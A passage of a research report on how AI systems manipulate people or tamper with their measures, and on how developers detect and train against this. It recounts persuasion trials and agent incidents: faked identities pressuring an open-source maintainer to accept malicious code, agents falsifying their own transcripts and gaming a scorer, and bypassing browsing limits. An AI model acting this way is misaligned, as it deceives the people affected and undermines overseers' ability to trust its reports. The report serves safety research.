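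An honest agent can influence people nearly as strongly. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent. At four points there were two defensible approaches, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case for that approach, and the specialists followed it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

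Under this report's working definition, that probably isn't manipulation, since the agent gave its honest reasons. But it is steering, and a search of the transcripts for guilt trips or false urgency would miss it. Such a search would also miss influence that involves no argument. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with over 2,500 participants, in which biased writing suggestions shifted people's views on subjects such as the death penalty. Warning participants about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift.

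### Larger studies of persuasion

The largest trials measure persuasion in general, including honest argument. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in *Science* with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of factual detail in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the person. Another large study, in *Nature*, found that AI could persuade voters in the US, Canada and Poland, again by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the institute, put the persuasive effect of frontier models at 12 to 16 percentage points.

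In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. On average, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case *for* the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

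In that study, however, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction could undo the damage done by arguing for it. Models instructed to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them at all. Its refusals are evidence about propensity, and they make its persuasive ability matter less, at least until someone finds a way around them.

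The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes two years of work, covering dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. The institute finds that AI can beat human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. Faisal's *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (2026) describes one of these studies, of 14,779 British adults, in which a conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%. Faisal also reports that AI raised three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

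That is a far larger effect on petitions than DeepMind's seven points, but the two aren't directly comparable because DeepMind's control group had read slanted arguments. A third of that group agreed to sign.

The institute also describes an incident involving someone who hadn't volunteered for a study. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, a model went outside its permitted scope and used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. We can't estimate a rate from one incident, but it shows that a model may try to influence people as a step towards another goal.

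Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models are good at persuasion but argues that meaningful influence may be harder to achieve outside the laboratory. Study participants are paid to sit through the conversation, whereas people at home can close the window and will hear from others before they vote or invest. This objection is strongest for a single political chat with an unfamiliar chatbot and much weaker for an assistant that someone already consults every day.

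### An adversary that learned from people's choices

The closest laboratory case of the closed-loop control described earlier dates from 2020 and involved no language model. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple games. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and finally tested the adversary on real people.

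In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary was meant to steer them toward one of them. It decided when each option would give a reward, but had to make the same number of rewards available on both. Participants chose the target option about 70% of the time. In another game, the adversary arranged a sequence of symbols so that participants made more mistakes when responding to them.

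The adversary was rewarded according to how the person behaved, and it chose each move based on what the person had just done. In the 2026 trials, the models could also react to what participants typed, but nobody trained them on how participants responded to their earlier attempts. Those trials may therefore understate what a system could do after optimizing against real people for months. However, clicking on coloured squares is very different from making a considered decision, so the 70% shouldn't be applied to decisions people care about.

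### Replacing the person with a model

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and ethics committees rightly limit what researchers can do to participants. Automated benchmarks avoid these constraints by having a second model play the user.

*CogManip* consists of 1,000 scenarios, such as a request for shopping advice or emotional support. Each gives the simulated user a personality and psychological weaknesses, and gives the tested model an objective that the user can't see. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

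Of the 13 models tested, only DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had average totals above 30. These four are also among the generally more capable models. But GPT-5.4 is just as capable and scored lower, so greater capability doesn't automatically make a model more manipulative.

The benchmark also rates how well the simulated user resisted, from 0 to 1. Resistance correlated at −0.89 with the manipulation total, and emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation of any single strategy (−0.81). Taken at face value, these results suggest that more manipulation works better, and that guilt and threats work best. The pattern was close to the opposite among DeepMind's human participants, where appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change.

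The human data is more trustworthy for three reasons. The same AI judge scored conversations for both manipulation and defeat of the user, so its own tendencies may account for some of the correlation. The correlation also uses 65 data points, each an average over 200 conversations, which hides how much individual users vary. Finally, a model told to play someone with a fear of abandonment may simply be following that instruction when it acts afraid.

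Shen and colleagues had 1,035 participants ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user rely on it. Participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the conversations with four published methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how much participants' beliefs had changed.

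Asking language models to predict the belief change directly worked better. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for 9% to 25% of the variation between people. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. This fits with El and Zou's finding that simulated shoppers came very close to the average preference of real ones, because a model can estimate a group's average well and still predict individuals poorly.

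Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. When they told Gemini only to help the simulated participant decide, the share was 1.9%. A propensity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the system prompt and the kind of user in the test.

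Some tests of propensity need no user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) gave 13 AI agents identical requests to choose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes, and varied only the information about the user. Over 325,000 runs, eight of the agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is hard to defend as good service to rich people who may prefer a better seat. The evaluator can compare the prices directly, without interpreting tone or guessing at beliefs. However, the method only works for outputs with a measurable result like price, and it doesn't show whether the user would have accepted the choice.

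Automated tests are best for finding out whether a model will try to manipulate people, in which situations, and whether an update has made it worse. A developer can rerun 1,000 scenarios overnight. These tests are poor at showing whether the attempt would succeed. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* argues that an automated evaluation can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but their effect depends on who reads them and what that person already thought. Randomized trials with people can measure that effect, though only for the model, prompt and population that the researchers chose.

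Even good trials leave out some of the people whom manipulation may harm most. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was ethical, but those people can still use chatbots outside the trial. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. If 2% of users are easily manipulated, a group of 1,200 contains about 24 of them, too few to change the average much.

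Most trials also end after one conversation. Gausen describes longer studies of AI companionship in which people came to want more of it while enjoying it less. Ratings taken before and after a single chat could not show this pattern.

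## Finding manipulation in deployed systems

Once a system is in use, its developer has records of people whom trials leave out, such as users in a crisis and users who come back every day for months. But there is no control group, and nobody asked these users what they believed before they started using the system. The developer has to work from conversations, ratings and logs of agents' actions, and can rerun some conversations with a detail changed.

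### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

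| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that there is a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

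Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them in the top right-hand cell. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because users who regret something usually have no reason to return to the same chat and say so.

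The rates measure something that overlaps with manipulation but is not identical to it. Anthropic stresses that the users took an active part. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and Claude obliged. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing in a flattering way, and it seldom invented facts. In most of these conversations the problem grew because the user asked for confirmation, got it, and built the next claim on it. If manipulation includes weakening someone's reasoning, then telling a frightened person that a technical glitch proves they are under surveillance is manipulation, whoever raised the idea. Drafting a break-up message on request probably isn't. The rates would also miss some manipulation, since a transcript of the travel assistant's crash stories would not show that it earned a commission on train tickets.

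The numbers are less precise than they look. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of the human's. Errors of one level can still distort the severe count, because moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. If the classifier rated one in ten moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the "severe" total. The first screening step also drops slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings on any measure.

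Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for beliefs, values and actions. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. A developer who looks for manipulation among complaints will therefore miss the cases where it worked best. Training on the ratings will reward manipulation, as OpenAI may have done before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

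A reward model can do better than raw ratings, though only slightly in this test. Sharma and colleagues had a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. The replies it picked were about as likely to be disempowering as replies chosen at random.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within those topics. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, which doesn't fit a sudden change in the model. It could also come from a change in which users give ratings. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and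 400 are complaints about broken code. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the worrying share rises from 3% to 4.3%, even though the same 30 conversations are worrying. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

A random sample of single conversations reveals little about what happens to one person over months. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study that instead collected the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person.

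The researchers sorted the messages using 28 codes, such as one for a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots often reinforced delusional beliefs, especially when the user had formed a close emotional bond with them.

All 19 took part because they had already been harmed, so the study can't show how common such harm is. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who weren't harmed, so it can't show that sycophancy caused the harm. If those users' chatbots flattered them just as much, something else, perhaps their circumstances, would have to explain why they weren't harmed. The logs do show how a delusion can develop over thousands of messages, which could help a developer decide what to search for in a larger sample.

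### What agents changed outside the conversation

Agents with tools leave traces outside the chat, and three cases from the second half of 2026 show why it helps to ask what each agent changed.

**Pressure on a maintainer.** In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes those 17 to nine of the model's 43 runs.

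In the most serious case, mentioned earlier, an agent tried to get an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. It created fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

This was an attempt to manipulate a person, because support from fictitious people is no reason to approve code and works only if the maintainer doesn't know they're fictitious. It wasn't tampering, because the agent didn't interfere with AISI's scoring of the challenge.

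**Altered transcripts.** The OpenAI agents that set up an unsanctioned message board that same month were working on a different cybersecurity evaluation, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents worked together to fool or alter the automated scorer. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

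This was tampering, but it served no purpose. The agents had found the answers to their tasks early on, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer made no such check. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the agents pursued an incentive that was not present. A developer who had examined only the real scoring rule would not have predicted the tampering.

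The evidence from this case is more about agents pressuring other agents than about agents pressuring people. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on another company's system, a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. False urgency like this would be a warning sign in a conversation with a person.

**Unwanted actions on websites.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

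The false tip is the hardest behaviour to classify. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip could have misled a detective, but the task didn't require changing what the police believed, so the tip looks like a side effect rather than manipulation. The other three behaviours bypassed access controls, which is a security problem but not manipulation or tampering if it didn't change anyone's beliefs or any measure of success.

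### Searching the records

AISI's security team discovered its incident because unusual network traffic set off an alert. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and the team worked out what the agents had done by reading transcripts afterwards.

Such searches can cover hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out others in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the omitted transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the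 same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first stage worked because a web address is easy to recognize. Guilt trips and selective evidence have no equally reliable marker. An agent can also influence the person it is talking to without any internet access.

An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence of whether it has manipulated anyone or anything. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, file access and long-term memory, and had twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks in February 2026. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. One agent was asked to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting email. It reset its email client instead, which cut off its own access to its mail, and didn't properly check that the secret was gone.

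Developers can compare the agent's claims with records it can't edit. For the office assistant described earlier, a developer could list every tracker row marked "supplier confirmed" and check whether the mail server holds a reply from that supplier. Someone should examine any row without a matching reply, although the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the assistant made a mistake or had learned to raise its score.

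### How many users to sample

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and that an assistant behaves badly only with them, as the trained models did in the 2024 targeting experiment. A developer wants to be 95% sure that a random sample contains at least one such user. The chance that *n* random users include none is 0.98ⁿ, so the sample has to satisfy

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

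which means 149 users. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate, here 3/0.02 = 150.

But one vulnerable user in the sample may not be enough. If the assistant misbehaves in only half of its conversations with such users, the developer needs to sample 299 users, with one conversation each, for a 95% chance of including a bad conversation. For something as rare as severe belief distortion in the Claude data, the developer needs about 3,900 conversations for the same chance, and a reviewer still has to recognize the bad one.

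The sample also has to be random. Even a large panel of volunteers who enjoy trying new features could contain no vulnerable users.

### When most alerts are false

Nobody can read every conversation, so developers use detectors. Take a detector that catches 95% of manipulative chats and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and suppose that 1 chat in 1,000 is manipulative. Out of 100,000 chats:

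- 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 999 of them.

The share of alerts that are right is therefore

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

or about 9%. A reviewer would read eleven or twelve flagged chats for each manipulative one. An automatic penalty for every flagged reply would mostly punish harmless ones.

The detector is more useful where manipulation is more common. If 8% of chats on some topic are manipulative, about 89% of the chats it flags will be manipulative. A second check on the flagged chats would also help. If it were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the chats flagged by both checks would be manipulative. But two language models are likely to make mistakes on similar chats, so the real gain would be smaller.

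Another option is to count alerts per user. Anthropic says its present safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time, so it suggests studying each user's chats together. Someone with 50 harmless chats has about a 0.16% chance of setting off four or more false alarms. If five of the 50 chats were manipulative, the user would set off at least four alarms about 98% of the time. These figures again assume that errors are independent, but a novelist who spends weeks writing dialogue for an abusive character could trigger dozens of false alarms. Following users across chats also requires keeping more data about them.

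### Reading the text and reading the model

The Claude study shows that text classifiers in 2026 can rate over a million conversations and roughly agree with people about how bad each one is. Akbulut and colleagues found that classifiers are less reliable on difficult cases, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a high score doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

A developer who runs the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while writing a reply. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize a property, such as dishonesty, from those numbers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chats raised an alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in their tests, which included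 a model hiding insider trading. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. One possible reason, based on the calculation above, is that most alerts would be false at these error rates wherever deception is rare.

How well probes work also depends on the kind of lie. In *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that existing lie detectors systematically miss some types, especially when the transcript alone doesn't show whether the model lied. Manipulation is even harder to detect because it needn't involve a lie. For example, a probe for false statements might miss the travel assistant's crash stories.

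Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor that as well. After the July incident, OpenAI used what the investigation had uncovered to improve its monitor. It then reviewed its agents' past reasoning with the improved monitor and found that cheating and unauthorized communication had both increased during training. The monitor should now be better at catching the same behaviour, but it may not catch new kinds.

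### Changing one fact about the user

In the strongest test available, the developer takes a conversation, changes one fact about the user, and compares the system's replies to the two versions. This test doesn't require a detector that can recognize manipulation in a single reply.

Suppose two users ask an assistant whether to move their savings into a fund with high fees. Their messages are identical, except that one mentions talking money over with their sister and the other mentions having had nobody to talk to since their husband died. If the assistant lists the fees only for the first user, the second user's loneliness made the difference. Either reply might look acceptable on its own, since many honest answers don't mention fees.

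The test also solves the sampling problem. Every pair contains a vulnerable user, so the developer doesn't need to wait for such users to turn up at a rate of one in fifty.

Replies vary even when nothing changes, so one pair proves little. Suppose a developer runs 200 pairs and has judges rate the replies without knowing which user got which. In 188 pairs the replies are equally good. In the other 12, the lonely user gets the worse reply 11 times. If loneliness made no difference, each of those 12 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 11 or more going against the lonely user would be

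(12 + 1) / 2¹² = 13/4,096 ≈ 0.3%

The judges have to rate whether a reply is worse for the user, not just different, because a good assistant should respond differently to someone recently bereaved, perhaps by suggesting that they wait before making a big decision.

Mireshghallah's comparison of shopping agents is a test of this kind, which varies the user's wealth. Ordinary users have invented rougher versions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines six months of posts and comments from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users had pretended to be a different person to see whether the chatbot's opinion changed. Others gave it deliberately bad business ideas, or put the same question to another model. The researchers searched for words related to flattery, so they mostly found people who had already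 noticed the problem. People whom a chatbot has successfully flattered are less likely to post about it.

The test's main weakness is that the developer has to guess which fact matters. The models in the 2024 experiment learned to target people who liked red, and few developers would think to swap that fact. Developers could use ratings to find candidates, for example by checking which kinds of users give a thumbs up to replies that a classifier marks as harmful. If the assistant has a memory, the developer also has to change the fact there, along with any hints of it in the user's spelling or tone.

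Long conversations are harder to test. Once the assistant gives a different reply, the user's next message no longer fits, so the developer must either compare only that reply or simulate the user. Actions in the outside world are even harder to test, because no one should send a real maintainer a second round of invented messages as an experiment.

### Why logs alone cannot establish intent

Ward and colleagues judge whether an agent intended an outcome by what it would have done if that outcome had been guaranteed. A log can't show this because it contains only what the agent did. The office assistant that wrongly marks a supplier as confirmed leaves the same log entry whether it misread an email or learned that such entries raise its score.

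It also matters what the agent believed was real. AISI isn't certain when its agents understood that they were acting on real people, or how far they believed the test was fictional. An agent that thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise would have left the same messages as one that knew the maintainer was real. This problem arises in practice, since in the four incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluation had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

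Written reasoning helps, but it is more output from the same system, and the models trained on simulated users used it to justify harmful advice. The July agents falsified parts of the transcripts that investigators later had to rely on. METR had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to review, so it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

Comparing runs under different conditions can help show why an agent acted as it did. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the rules. The faulty prompt does not explain every case, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. An evaluator could also test the agent in a closed copy of the environment, with a simulated maintainer who accepts its code immediately in half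 of the runs. If the agent created fake identities only in the other half, that would be good evidence that it did so to get the code approved.

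## Training a model so that manipulation does not pay

Detecting manipulation in a deployed system does not remove its cause. If the next round of training still rewards changing people, the manipulation can return in a form that detectors miss. This happened when researchers filtered out the worst conversations and their models learned subtler manipulation. A more lasting fix is to change the training so that a model gets no reward from altering a person or sensor. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but each leaves some ways for manipulation to be rewarded.

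### Scoring only the present step

The simplest remedy is to reward the model over a shorter time horizon. Changing a person usually lowers the reward at first and raises it later, as it did for the polarizing news recommender. If training scores each article only on whether the reader clicks on it, the article gets no credit for the later clicks it made possible.

Carroll and colleagues describe three ways in which the horizon, the number of steps over which a system is scored, matters. A short horizon prevents slow influence, because a system scored over three steps can't learn a plan that takes ten. This also rules out patiently teaching someone a difficult idea. A short horizon can also make influence lose more reward than it gains, as with Bob, whose conversion to conspiracy theories increases total reward only at horizons above two. But it can also exclude the later losses that influence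 causes, in which case shortening the horizon makes the problem worse.

Clickbait is their example of a hidden harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who trusts a site clicks on 50% of plain headlines and 80% of misleading ones. After one misleading headline, the reader distrusts the site, and the rates fall to 20% for plain headlines and 30% for misleading ones. A recommender with a horizon of one visit always picks the misleading headline, because it gets more clicks whether or not the reader trusts the site. Over ten visits, this gives an expected 0.8 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.5 clicks, compared with 5 for plain headlines. A recommender with a horizon of two visits starts with a plain headline, because a plain headline followed by a misleading one gives 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 expected clicks, while two misleading ones give 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If it makes a new two-visit plan at each visit, it always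 shows the plain headline.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of situations where a person's outlook can change only once, and permanently, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change if the average reward per step is higher afterwards. Changing the horizon therefore discourages some kinds of influence but encourages others.

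Chatbots have the same problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, points out that developers usually train on comparisons of replies within a single session. These favour replies that agree with users and validate their views, even when disagreement would serve them better.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested scoring the whole conversation, using simulated users, and found that the reward model was still easy to game. As training went on, the model's reward-model score kept rising, while its score on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. Single-turn training produced much the same curves and some of the same habits, such as stacking several questions in one reply. Adding penalties for these habits as they emerged kept the benchmark score high, but that approach depends on noticing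 each habit.

A horizon of one can also be hard to enforce, and the failures under population-based training are stronger evidence of this than the failures under Q-learning. When Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent an artificial memory of defecting and fixed its starting state, it kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs despite a discount factor of zero. Without that setup, it always learned to defect, as a short-sighted agent should.

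### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping for cases where each learner optimizes only for immediate reward, but the process that selects among learners also takes later reward into account. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at every step each learner moves to the next copy. By the time a learner's influence on a copy produces a benefit, that learner has moved on and another receives the benefit.

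Their lever-and-target test shows how this affects selection. With a target variance of 1, an honest learner has an expected error of 2. A learner that steers has a lever error of 1.25, and if it has just arrived in a copy where the last learner was honest, its target error is still 1, for a total of 2.25. The honest learner that replaces it gets an error of 1 because the target is now predictable. The software therefore rates the steering learner worst and its successor best.

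Swapping reduced steering in these tests to nearly the level seen without population-based training. In the Q-learning test, no run ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping worked less well in small populations with frequent selection. Ten learners compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in the news recommender. All the copies began with the same users, but each recommender's choices changed the users in its copy, so a recommender moved to another copy found users with different tastes. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit environments that diverge like this. When Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation, swapping seemed to reduce the drift in users' interests at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further. They also point out that each recommender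 eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

This would be difficult to apply to a commercial chatbot. If the same model talks to a user on Monday and Tuesday, it benefits on Tuesday from whatever it did on Monday, no matter which server runs it. The company would need several separately trained models and would have to keep moving each user from one to the next.

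### Holding the reader's mood fixed

Path-specific objectives, the remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose, keep the long horizon and remove one route from the score. The developer names the delicate state, such as a reader's mood, and chooses a default action, such as showing a neutral article. The score of any other action is then

score(a) = expected reward if the agent does a, but the delicate state develops as it would have under the default

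Suppose article A gets one click now and five later, because it makes the reader angry and angry readers click more. If the reader had stayed calm, it would have gotten only three later clicks. Article B gets two clicks now and three later, and leaves the reader in the same mood as the neutral article would.

| | Clicks now | Later clicks, real mood | Later clicks, default mood | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
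|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Article B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A scores higher than B under ordinary scoring, 6 to 5, but lower when the mood is held fixed, 4 to 5. The developer did not have to specify which moods are good, only that the agent should gain nothing by changing them.

A path-specific objective gives the agent no incentive to change people's moods or to preserve them. Penalizing changes in mood would instead give it an incentive to keep people as they are, even when they have good reason to change.

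Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the indifference with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing in the way of the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent whose score treats the person as still standing there takes the long route, because pushing wouldn't raise its score. But if one of its occasional random moves happens to push the person in, it then takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to changes without seeking them. This is less reassuring when the agent's outputs affect readers, because an assistant that had angered someone by accident would go on to serve whatever angry people click on.

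**Accidental influence has to be harmless.** Suppose an article C earns three clicks now and would earn three later from a calm reader, but also happens to infuriate people. Its path-specific score is 6, so it beats B. Training has not rewarded the anger, but the reader is still angry. The method therefore depends on the delicate state being stable, which is hard to prove, though a single bad case can disprove it.

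**The score is hard to estimate.** Article A's score of 4 depends on what readers would do if they read A but stayed as calm as if they had read something else. A trial that shows A to one group and the neutral article to another can't measure this, because the first group will be angry and the second won't have read A. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects last more than one time step, experiments can't identify these quantities without further assumptions.

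They suggest three approximations: simulating how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy, using a simple rule for how it tends to change, or freezing it at its current value. In the recommender simulation, all three slowed the drift by similar amounts, though simulating the trusted policy worked slightly better, and each added less than 15% to the training time. But in that experiment, the researchers had direct access to users' simulated interests. In a real product, the developer has to infer mood from clicks and words and think of every delicate variable. If the list includes anger but omits loneliness, the agent can still increase its reward by making people lonely.

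### Replacing outcomes with a forecast

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", combines short-sighted training with far-sighted judgement. Training looks at one step at a time, and the reward for that step is

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer makes the estimate without observing what the step leads to. For the two articles, an editor might value A's later effects at 1 and B's at 3. B then wins by 5 to 2, and the later clicks that A would really have earned never enter the calculation. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

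The paper compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods in each:

- **Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, for instance with the same answer every time, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.
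- **Reviewing loan applications.** The same model summarized an application and then made a decision from the summary. A monitor penalized the summary for mentioning a characteristic that the decision was supposed to ignore. Ordinary training led the model to convey the characteristic through the summary's tone, which the monitor missed. With MONA it did not.
- **Pushing a block past a camera.** In the grid world described earlier, an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that a neural network trained in the ordinary way did so in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

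Between the two extremes in the grid world, the agent became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. As the approval became noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizon produced good work without tampering.

A model trained with MONA misses out on good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. The MONA paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game went, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, the paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when better monitoring and case-by-case fixes seemed enough. That advice assumed weak systems and low stakes, so it is less convincing now that agents have falsified their own transcripts during a real break-in.

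MONA does not prevent misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step, such as flattering a user or telling them that a failed booking went through. Much of the harm in the experiments with simulated users was of this kind, so MONA would probably not have prevented it. The MONA paper recommends making each step as large as the overseer can accurately judge, but no larger. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step being judged.

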